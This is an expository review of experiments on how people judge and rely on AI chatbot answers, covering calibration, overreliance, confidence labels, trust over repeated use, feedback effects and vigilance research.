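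The researchers compared the readers' confidence with the probability that the model itself assigned to its answer, which users normally don't see. For a multiple-choice question, this was the probability of the chosen letter relative to the other three. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability of "true".

They measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups the ratings into bands of similar confidence and finds the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more ratings:

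ECE = Σ (ratings in band ÷ all ratings) × |average confidence in band − share correct in band|

An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 is perfect. The measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The calibration gap is the readers' ECE minus the model's, and the discrimination gap is the model's AUC minus the readers'.

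Suppose a model gives ten answers and six are right. A reader who rates every answer 60% likely to be right is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of |0.6 − 0.6| = 0. But she gives the same rating to both answers in each of the 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right answer and a wrong one. If each tie counts as half, as is usual, her AUC is 12/24 = 0.5. Another reader rates the six right answers at 90% and the four wrong ones at 70%. His ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.34, worse than that of any group in the study, but his AUC is 1 because he rates every right answer above every wrong one.

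These were the results for ordinary explanations:

| Model | ECE, model | ECE, readers | AUC, model | AUC, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (multiple choice) | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 (multiple choice) | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini (trivia) | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

On the multiple-choice questions, readers' calibration errors came mainly from overconfidence, which the ECE alone does not distinguish from underconfidence. On trivia the calibration gap was only 0.024, so readers' confidence was about as well calibrated as the model's. The discrimination gap was large in all three groups, and largest for trivia. If the ratings follow the normal distributions assumed in signal detection theory, the readers' AUCs correspond to a d′ of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the models' to about 0.9 to 1.1. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained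 useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

People who thought they knew a subject did not appear to be better at telling correct AI answers from incorrect ones. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, participants who expected to get more than half of a topic's questions right had an AUC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the rest, and there was no evidence of a real difference.

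Longer explanations made people more confident but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In the second experiment, the long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Confidence was highest for the long version and lowest for the nine-word one. The average AUC, which measures how well readers distinguished right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

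### How often people accept a wrong answer

A confidence rating doesn't show what someone would do with the answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles that, like the bat-and-ball problem, have a tempting wrong answer, and let most participants consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short justification either way. The three experiments and a small online replication had 1,372 participants in total.

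In the first experiment, 121 people worked without AI and 238 had access to the chatbot. The third experiment added a group that learned after each puzzle whether they were right, and earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer. The table shows the percentage of puzzles people solved.

| | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
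| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, a chatbot with the wrong answer lowered people's accuracy by 14 points, and one with the right answer raised it by 25. These figures cover all the puzzles, including those where participants never opened the chat.

The acceptance rates are much higher, but they cover only the puzzles on which people chose to consult the chatbot, slightly more than half. On those, people followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8%. Of all the puzzles for which the chatbot had a wrong answer, people consulted it and followed its advice on about 42%.

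Even that figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give to these puzzles anyway, so someone who had already settled on the wrong answer and then saw the chatbot agree would count as following it. Shaw and Nave call the acceptance of wrong answers "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. But the experiments recorded only people's answers, and some participants may have thought about the puzzle and found the chatbot's justification convincing. The 14-point drop is the better measure of harm because it comes from a randomized comparison and doesn't depend on assumptions about what people were thinking.

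Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77.0% with the chatbot and 65.3% without it, although about half its answers were wrong. People who happened to be shown more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, where participants rated their confidence in each answer, their confidence was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. They were still more likely to be correct on puzzles where they felt more confident.

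Among people who consulted the chatbot, rewards and feedback raised the share who rejected its wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2%, up from 87.6%), so they had become more discriminating as well as more suspicious. Participants can't have acquired much new skill in seven puzzles, so part of the original failure must have come from low effort or misplaced trust. The experiment changed rewards and feedback together, so their separate effects are unknown.

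The chatbot's wrong answers still lowered the accuracy of motivated people. They solved 64.2% of puzzles without AI but only 45.5% when it was wrong, a difference of 19 points, compared with 12 points for people without rewards or feedback. People who try harder get more puzzles right on their own, so wrong answers from the chatbot can lower their scores further. The comparison is rough because each person attempted only one puzzle without AI.

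### Giving an answer instead of "I don't know"

People may also fail to notice that they have no good grounds for an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants were asked six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, answered almost all of the questions wrongly.

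In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared automatically, as it does at the top of many search results, and the rates were 35% and 1%.

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. When no money was at stake, they were correct on 9.2% of questions, against 27.5% for people without AI. Some of them must have given up answers they knew or would have guessed correctly. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without. This suggests that people with AI answered more questions mainly because they believed the advice, and less because they had become willing to answer when unsure.

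In three of the experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Under these rules, answering makes money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI and money at stake were 73.5% confident on average, so they had reason to answer, but they were right only 17% of the time. They lost about 6 cents a question, while those without AI lost about 1 cent.

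The money made people more careful. In that experiment, they consulted the AI on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and the share they got right rose from 10% to 17%. In the next experiment, with a reminder of the payments at every question, people with AI declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, but people with the same payments and no AI declined 41%.

Newer models would have given better advice. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the questions, all three failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually correct.

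### How people behave when they miss planted errors

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people while they did three tasks with a chatbot based on GPT-4. Participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted a wrong ranking in the first task, 11 errors in the second and 20 in the third. One of the 11 errors said that sneezing flushed out "cells" instead of "particulates". The researchers instructed the chatbot to defend the errors if anyone questioned them.

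The researchers split the recordings into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar sequences of actions, and looked for groups in which people had kept unusually many or few errors. They found five patterns:

| Activity | People who kept more errors | People who kept fewer errors |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Pasted whole paragraphs five or six times a minute, with little editing | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the text |
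| Starting the task | No distinctive pattern | Scrolled through the task page before doing anything else |
| Ranking items | Went back to the chatbot for each item | Read its answer once, then ranked the items on their own |
| Editing the summary | Moved quickly around the page and pasted long passages at the end | Made small changes at particular places |
| Asking the chatbot | Paused for a long time, typed and deleted a question, then accepted the reply | No distinctive pattern |

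Only nine people showed the behaviour in the last row. They seem to have had some doubt, but they checked with the chatbot that had made the error. Because the chatbot defended its mistakes, asking it again gave them no independent evidence. Participants could also use search engines, and a search could have exposed a false admission price or an invented attraction.

The scoring partly explains the link between pasting and missed errors. For the summary and the trip, Liu and colleagues counted how many of all the planted errors remained in the participant's final text, so someone who pasted more of the chatbot's text would keep more errors even if they read it just as carefully. The study also can't show that habits such as reading the task first help people catch errors, since conscientious people may be more likely to do both. Participants had 15 minutes per task, and the researchers made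 the tasks hard enough that participants would need the chatbot to finish in time. Some of the pasting was probably a reasonable response to the deadline.

### Remedies and their costs

Not all the supporting material a chatbot can show with its answer helps people find errors. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. They then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with help from a fictitious model called "Theta". They varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it had links to sources.

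Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers from Theta. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. In signal detection terms, the explanations seem mainly to have made people less suspicious, while the sources helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Sources also have drawbacks. People were more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question when an answer came with sources, an explanation or both, which is a problem when the answer is wrong. Following a link takes time, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study of AI search in which people rarely did so. The sources can be irrelevant or invented.

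People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. Here, readers used an error that was visible in the text. But the contradictions came from real chatbot output and were not randomly assigned, so the contradictory explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. Developers could highlight contradictions for readers, but removing them without correcting the answer would take away a useful warning.

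In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, explanations began with a phrase showing how sure the chatbot was, such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence followed the wording closely. To estimate what would happen if the wording always matched the model's internal probability, the researchers kept only the ratings from cases where the two matched. For GPT-3.5, the readers' ECE was 0.150, compared with 0.264 for ordinary explanations, and their AUC was 0.694, compared with 0.589. Both measures also improved for the other two models.

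These results come from a simulation and are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best scores on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the GPT-3.5 figures were an ECE of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649, both still better than the figures for ordinary explanations.

The matched wording did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it. That may be enough for error detection, since a reader who doubts an answer can look it up, though the trivia experiments did not allow this. The model's explanations of its uncertainty can also be wrong. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to explain briefly why it was unsure of a correct answer about two colliding carts, it gave a spurious reason for doubt and then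 a different, wrong answer.

Confidence labels are a simpler version of the same idea. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The advice came from a script and was right half the time. Eight puzzles had helpful labels, with high confidence for right advice and low for wrong advice. Seven had the reverse, and five had medium confidence. The researchers call the helpful labels "calibrated", though they varied something closer to discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right advice from wrong.

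Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points from the first answer to the second when the confidence labels were helpful, but by only 2 points when they were reversed. Misleading labels led people to accept wrong advice marked as high-confidence and reject correct advice marked as low-confidence.

Labels on real systems would fall between these extremes. The models that Steyvers and colleagues tested had AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78, so if one right and one wrong answer were paired at random, the wrong one would get the higher confidence score roughly a quarter of the time. Labels based on those scores would help readers on average but sometimes steer them towards an error.

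Another remedy is to have people answer before they see the AI's answer. They can then compare the two, and their first answer records what they could do unaided. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing functions, a family of designs that includes answering first, can reduce overreliance. Liu and colleagues list two drawbacks, which are more mental effort and a risk of relying too little on correct advice.

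The experiment on confidence labels, in which everyone answered before seeing the advice, may show both the benefit and the second drawback. People who started with the right answer kept it more often than not, even when wrong advice had a high-confidence label. But those who started with a wrong answer also usually kept it when right advice had a low-confidence label. No group saw the advice first, so Fregosi and colleagues can't say how much of this reluctance to switch came from having already answered.

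Answering first is also hard to apply to long texts, because people are unlikely to write their own summary of a report before reading the chatbot's. An easier version might be to note beforehand what the summary should contain. Some people in the log study who kept fewer errors did something similar, and one reported having "a rough outline in my mind" before turning to the chatbot.

### Whether the trust was misplaced

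Most of these experiments showed people far more errors than they would meet in ordinary use. The puzzle chatbot and the scripted adviser were wrong half the time, and the film adviser was wrong almost always. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the full range of model confidence, so many of them were hard. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a large sample of trivia questions correctly but only 63% of those in the experiment.

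Testing people on selected questions can make sensible people look overconfident. Suppose someone has learned from experience that a chatbot is right about 80% of the time, so she rates every trivia answer as 80% likely to be correct. Her calibration error would be 5 points on the large sample and 17 points on the selected questions, even though her ratings and the chatbot are the same in both cases.

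The objection does not explain all of the overconfidence. PaLM 2 answered 51% of the full set of MMLU questions correctly and 50% of the selected ones, so selection made almost no difference to its accuracy. Yet its readers had the worst calibration. The objection is also weaker against the low AUCs, because discrimination between right and wrong answers does not depend directly on the share that are wrong. A person who expects 80% of answers to be right should still feel less sure of the wrong ones if anything in the text indicates that they are wrong.

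Some of the deference was reasonable. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They would have done slightly better by always agreeing with it. Even the chatbot that was wrong half the time did not make people solve fewer puzzles overall. In the first puzzle experiment, people with the chatbot solved about 51% of puzzles, averaged over right and wrong advice, against 46% for people without it. Motivated people were the only ones who did not benefit, solving 63% with the chatbot and 64% without it.

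Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results can't reflect sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. That seems too strong, since whether it is sensible to trust a source depends on what a person has reason to believe about it. The participants' confidence was badly mistaken but not necessarily foolish, because they had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail, and many had probably had good answers from chatbots before.

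Whether an answer is worth checking also depends on how much an error costs and how long the check takes. If 2% of answers are wrong, each error costs $200 and a check finds half the errors, then a check saves $2 on average. That is less than the $2.50 that five minutes of work costs at $30 an hour. If an error costs $10,000, the same check saves $100. The argument for deference is therefore weakest where errors are expensive or checking is quick. The logic puzzles are quick to check, since anyone who tries the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball problem can see within seconds that the sum is wrong.

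Puzzles also differ from ordinary reading. They have one short answer, people know they are being tested, and each puzzle contains a trap that psychologists chose because most people fall into it. In a report or a medical summary, the mistake may be one wrong number among hundreds of correct statements, and the reader has to notice that there is something to check. People may do worse there than in the experiments, but they may also do better because they can look things up and often know the subject.

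Asking people how confident they are may change whether they choose to answer. In the film experiment that asked for a confidence rating after every question, people without AI or money at stake declined to answer 17% of the questions, compared with 32% to 44% in the other four experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that the rating had encouraged guessing and dropped it from the later experiments.

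## Experiments that follow trust over repeated interactions

People who accept a wrong answer from a chatbot may become more careful once they have seen it fail, or they may get used to the chatbot and check its answers less. Several experiments have tested this by giving people a series of answers from the same system and recording how their trust or reliance changes. These changes depend largely on whether people find out afterwards which answers were wrong.

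### Five conversations with the same assistant

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rate their confidence in each answer. Average accuracy was 49%, about what guessing would give. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, GPT-4.5, and could change their answers. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for each time, whether true or false.

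In the first experiment, with 123 students, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong on the first four questions. Students saw the correct answer after every conversation. Among students whose original answer the assistant argued against, the share who switched rose from 80% to 95% over the four questions when the assistant was always right. It fell from 77% to 54% when the assistant was right half the time, and from 56% to 35% when it was always wrong.

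These trends come from an exploratory analysis, and each percentage represents only about 20 students, because the assistant disagreed with each student on just two of the first four questions. The gap on the first question can't reflect trust, since no student had yet seen the assistant succeed or fail. It probably arose because true answers were easier to defend.

The fifth question was a better test because the assistant always argued against the student's answer and was right for about half of the students, whatever its earlier record. A second experiment repeated the first with 128 other students but didn't tell them the correct answers along the way. The table shows how many students switched to the assistant's answer on the fifth question.

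| Assistant's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, students relied less on the assistant that had been wrong. Without it, four wrong answers in a row made no difference.

On the fifth question, 61% of students followed an assistant they had just seen fail four times. But the question was one that each student had been very unsure about, and Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Students also rated the assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, which means that many followed advice from a source they said they didn't trust.

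Feedback did not help the students recognise which of the assistant's claims were false. On the fifth question of the first experiment, they accepted 82% of its false answers and 76% of its true ones, and their accuracy fell from 51% before the conversation to 47% after it. These results give no evidence that they could tell good advice from bad. They had learned how much to trust the assistant overall, which changes the criterion but not sensitivity.

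### Giving up a correct answer

Students might have followed the assistant only because they had no firm opinion. The third experiment tested this with 420 students. Its last question was the one each student had already answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly assigned students to get feedback or not, which was fairer than comparing two experiments run at different times.

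They also tested whether conversation itself builds trust. Half the conditions replaced it with a one-line hint that named an answer and gave no reasons. These are the percentages of students who gave up their correct answer:

| | Assistant always right before | Assistant always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
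| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

The difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant, so students without feedback again showed no sign of learning which assistant was unreliable. With feedback, the assistant's record mattered for both conversations and hints. People can therefore learn how much to rely on a chatbot from its past accuracy, without building a relationship with it. Conversations were more persuasive than hints overall, with 42% of students switching compared with 17%.

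Feedback also seems to have made the first error more convincing when it came from the assistant that had always been right. Among students who talked with this assistant, 67% of those who had seen it succeed four times gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had not seen its record. None of the planned tests compared these two groups directly, but the gap is large. Trusting a source with a perfect record is sensible and usually works, but it leaves people less protected when the source makes a mistake.

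Jones and colleagues emphasize a different pattern more, that trust in the assistant "appears to start high and is lost rather than gained". Their evidence for the loss is stronger than their evidence against a gain. In the fourth experiment, 83% of people switched when the AI argued against their answer to the first question, before it had any track record. On the fifth question, 90% switched if the AI had always been right, but the difference was not significant. However, by design, three quarters of the answers included in the first-question figure were true, compared with half on the fifth question. In a follow-up comparison that accounted for this, the share who switched rose from 74% to 90%, and the difference was just significant.

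### Human advisers

The fourth experiment replaced the students with American adults recruited online and compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The human advisers were other participants, and the researchers told them which answer to defend. Everyone who received advice also got feedback.

Across all five questions, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. Past accuracy also mattered much more for the AI than for the human advisers. On the fifth question, 90% of people switched to the AI's answer if it had always been right, and 55% did if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, too close to show a difference. The researchers had introduced both as "an advisor", but 94% of people who talked to the AI realised it was an AI.

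This doesn't show that people trust AI more than a competent human. The human advisers were not experts, and about half the time they had to argue against the answer they had originally chosen. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements, such as "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall", in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. Someone who had seen such an adviser turn out right might reasonably have thought it was luck. A comparison with a doctor or a lawyer could give a different result.

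### How far the results apply

The experiment's design partly explains why students failed to learn without feedback. They had answered two of the first four questions correctly. The always-right assistant agreed with those two answers, and the always-wrong one agreed with their two mistakes. Because students were about equally confident in all four answers, they could identify the unreliable assistant only from the assistants' arguments.

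People usually have better information than that. In a 2000 experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger, participants guessed the dates of historical events and received advice but no feedback, yet they still learned something about how good their advisers were. One possible reason is that even a person who doesn't know when the US constitution was signed can tell that 1450 is a bad guess. A chatbot user who knows something about a subject could learn in the same way from the chatbot's worst mistakes.

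Students resisted false claims to some extent. On the first four questions of the third experiment's conversations without feedback, the assistant persuaded them in 81% of its attempts when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. Yet those who had resisted false claims were no more wary of the assistant on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. Such caution would have been reasonable, because 45% of the answers that people across the study gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Disagreeing with the assistant was therefore weak evidence that it was unreliable.

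Knowing more helped people resist false claims, at least when they were confident. In a pooled analysis of all four experiments, people who were 50% confident in their original answer were about equally likely to switch to a true answer or a false one. At 90% confidence, they were about 17 percentage points more likely to switch to a true answer than to a false one. But people who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting persuasion.

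The setting is also unusual because the researchers told the model to persuade as effectively as possible and allowed it to invent facts. An ordinary chatbot makes most of its mistakes unintentionally and may back down when a user objects. GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded despite its instructions. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half its ten-day size. When the model had to argue for day five instead of the correct answer, day nine, it conceded in more than half of the conversations. GPT-5 never conceded in the fourth experiment, though the researchers had dropped the questions on which models conceded most often.

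Participants earned nothing for accuracy, and the first three experiments used students at one university. Each person also had only five short conversations in one session. Someone who uses a chatbot for months has many more chances to learn about it, but also more time to form a habit of accepting its answers.

### Why unseen errors teach nothing

A reader who misses an error counts the answer as a success. Suppose a chatbot is wrong in 20% of its answers, and a reader notices a quarter of those errors and never objects to a right answer. She sees it fail 5% of the time and concludes that it is 95% accurate. If that makes her read less carefully, and she now notices only one error in ten, the chatbot will seem 98% accurate. Her conclusion is reasonable given what she has seen, but the chatbot is still only 80% accurate, so experience has made her overtrust worse.

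Outside feedback breaks this cycle because it doesn't depend on what the reader notices. It can also make people more selective. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, rewards and feedback together led people to reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

How quickly people get feedback depends on what they use the chatbot for. Code that fails to run produces an error message within seconds. A spreadsheet formula that gives a negative number of employees is also obviously wrong. Mistakes in a historical summary produce no such sign, and a reader who repeats them may never find out. Financial, dietary and career advice fall in between, because the results may take months to appear and many other things affect them. An applicant who used a chatbot's cover letter and didn't get the job can't tell whether the letter was to blame.

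Even immediate feedback can leave errors undiscovered. A program may run without an error message and still calculate the wrong tax. A working link may lead to a real article that doesn't support the claim. Users have to decide to check for such errors, and people who trust the system have less reason to do so.

Feedback on an answer also doesn't show whether the explanation was correct. One question Jones and colleagues used was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real ball. In 11 conversations, GPT-5 argued for the right answer but got a detail wrong, typically the height of Mount Everest at that scale. For example, it gave a height of about 0.15 mm, when the correct figure is about 0.04 mm. Participants then learned that the answer was right, but not that the number was wrong.

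### Trust after visible errors

In several experiments, people's trust in AI fell with experience when they could see its errors, so using AI does not simply make people more trusting.

In an early study, *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people bet on whether a language system's answers were correct. The system showed how confident it was in each answer, and sometimes its confidence was badly wrong. A few such cases were enough to damage people's trust and the quality of their bets, and neither recovered easily.

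Confident errors damaged trust more than correct but unsure answers did, although the two were equally costly for someone betting on the system's answers. This makes some sense outside the experiment, where believing a confident error can do more harm than double-checking a correct answer. But the loss of trust also made people bet less well. Lower trust is not the same as better judgment, because someone who stops believing a system altogether will reject its right answers along with its wrong ones.

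In *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Rejc (2026) studied early errors. Eighteen people operated a juice-mixing machine while wearing augmented-reality headsets, which display text and images over the wearer's view of the room. They could ask an AI assistant for instructions or read a manual in the same display. In the first of three tasks, the assistant gave wrong instructions for 3 of the 16 steps. It made no mistakes in the other two, and the manual was correct throughout.

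Average trust in the AI fell from 3.08 to 2.63 on a five-point scale after the first task and did not recover, even though the assistant was always right from then on. Among the eleven people who had followed at least one of the wrong instructions, trust fell only slightly, from 3.14 to 2.92. Among the seven who had followed none, it fell from 2.98 to 2.17. This would make sense if only those who noticed the errors had a reason to lower their trust. However, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant and, with so few people, could easily be due to chance. A second questionnaire, about trust in language models, showed no significant change.

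People who trusted the AI more after the first task had also followed more of its wrong instructions. Rejc interprets this as a sign that trust leads to overreliance, but participants gave these trust ratings after the errors. They may have followed the instructions because they trusted the AI, or kept trusting it because they didn't notice the errors. Baseline trust would be a better predictor, but the two groups differed little on it.

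In the betting study and the juice-mixing study, a few early errors seem to have had a lasting effect on trust. That could protect users if the system is unreliable, but it could also make them ignore a system that has since improved. This is a practical concern when companies replace their models every few months.

### Expectations carried between tasks

People use the same chatbot for many kinds of work, and it may be better at some than at others. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people's experience with one task affects what they expect in the next. In the study, 240 American adults did three tasks in random order: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. On each of the ten items in a task, participants could answer themselves or let the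 AI answer. The AI's answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. After every item, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of getting the next one right.

People who ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. If people's estimates had matched the AI's true accuracy by the end of each task, someone coming from the picture questions would have started the travel task with an estimate 18 to 24 points higher than someone coming from the grammar task, even though the AI's accuracy on travel was the same for both.

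Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset of trust between tasks as the rational response, which seems too strict. A system that does badly on one task may well be poor in general, so some carry-over is sensible when users know little else about it. Carry-over misled people in this experiment because the researchers had fixed the three accuracy levels independently. The 30% accuracy on the grammar task is also odd, because it is worse than tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question, and few real products would be that bad.

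Within each task, people changed their estimates in the right direction but too slowly. The researchers compared them with a Bayesian rule, which gives the change that the evidence justifies:

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) ÷ (n + t)

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the number of answers seen so far, and n is the number of answers that the person's starting belief is worth as evidence. Someone who starts at 60% with an n of 4 and then sees a wrong answer should change by (0 − 0.6) ÷ 5, or −12 percentage points, to 48%. People in the experiment moved about half as far as they should have under the rule, which in this example would leave them at 54%. The researchers estimated n by asking people in advance how a right or wrong answer would change their belief, so participants reacted less than their own predictions implied.

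Slow updating may be consistent with the betting study, in which a few errors did lasting damage to trust. The rate of one half is an average over right and wrong answers of all kinds, and some people may still react strongly to a striking failure. Dhuliawala and colleagues also found that the same person could hold different expectations for different types of question. That is compatible with a carry-over of 3 to 4 points in 10, since most of the difference does not carry over.

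A user who has seen a chatbot write excellent emails may therefore trust it a little too much when asking about drug interactions. A clumsy joke could likewise make people doubt its correct arithmetic. Participants in this experiment saw the correct answer every time, so they could correct their expectations within ten items. A user who moves from a task with visible results, such as coding, to one without them, such as summarising history, would not have that opportunity.

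### Learning to recognise machine text

Feedback can quickly improve at least one kind of judgment about AI text, which is whether a machine wrote it. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 native Czech speakers pairs of short passages. Each pair contained the original continuation of a human text and a continuation by GPT-4o. Participants judged 17 pairs, and a randomly chosen half learned after each pair whether they had been right.

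Participants with feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those without it. Only the group with feedback improved during the experiment, and their odds of being right rose by about 5% with each pair. Participants without feedback often held mistaken ideas about machine writing, such as that it would be stiff or hard to read. Some were wrong on most of the pairs, presumably because they applied such an idea consistently. People without feedback were right less than half the time when they were most confident, a problem that feedback largely removed.

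How often people used AI made no significant difference in either group. The five frequent users whom Russell and colleagues tested did far better, but they read whole English articles. The Czech passages were about 100 words long, which gave readers much less style to recognise.

People who write with a chatbot every day do get a kind of feedback about style, because they know that every answer they read was written by a machine. This may be how those five frequent users learned to recognise machine-written text. But the answers aren't marked as true or false, so the same year of heavy use could give them thousands of lessons about style and only a few about accuracy.

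The Czech experiment separates the two abilities particularly clearly. Milička and colleagues told GPT-4o that its text didn't need to be factually correct as long as the style fitted. In one passage, a mushroom expert named Patrik says that he loves mushrooms, then that he loves their smell, shape and colours. The repetition suggests that a machine wrote the passage, but it contains no factual claim to check. When passages did make factual claims, participants could ignore whether the claims were true, because the feedback was only about who had written the text.

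Feedback about authorship could not have taught readers to find errors, because true and false passages by the same machine would both get the label "generated by AI". A reader who learned to treat machine style as a sign of error would reject accurate AI text and might check false human writing less carefully.

Training people to find errors would require feedback about the errors themselves. Such training might work well for faulty inferences and contradictions, which readers can learn to look for in the text. It would help less with errors such as a wrong date, which readers can't detect from the text alone. For those, practice could at most teach readers which kinds of claim are worth looking up.

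## Monitoring experiments in which errors are rare

People who know how to find errors may still miss a larger share of them when errors are rare. So if an AI system becomes more reliable, its users can overlook a larger share of its mistakes without having lost any skill. Psychologists have studied this problem since the Second World War, mostly with radar screens, cockpit gauges and X-ray images rather than text.

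### Falling attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, Royal Air Force crews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay and watched their radar for German submarines. According to *Workload Transition*, a report from the US National Research Council, the observers were extensively trained and highly motivated, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. The air force asked for research on the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a simplified task called the Clock Test.

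In an experiment Mackworth published in 1948, volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer step around a blank dial once a second. Twelve times in each half hour, the pointer jumped twice as far as usual, and they had to press a key when they saw this. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26% in the second, with little change after that. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not get worse.

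Rest prevents the decline, so it isn't a loss of skill, but researchers disagree about what changes. In many such experiments hits and false alarms fall together, which suggests a higher criterion (people need to be more suspicious before they respond). In 1979 Raja Parasuraman reported that sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from everything else, also falls when events come quickly and people have to compare each one with something in memory. David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued in 2016 that much of this apparent loss is an artefact. When false alarms are close to zero they can hardly fall further, so a rising criterion lowers only the hits, and this reduces d′, the calculated measure of sensitivity. The same problem could affect a study of reviewers who almost never object to AI text.

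The decline may be smaller for readers. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in these experiments are brief, while a medical scan stays on the screen until the viewer moves on. Text also stays in place, so readers who notice that their minds have wandered can go back.

### Complacency when automation works steadily

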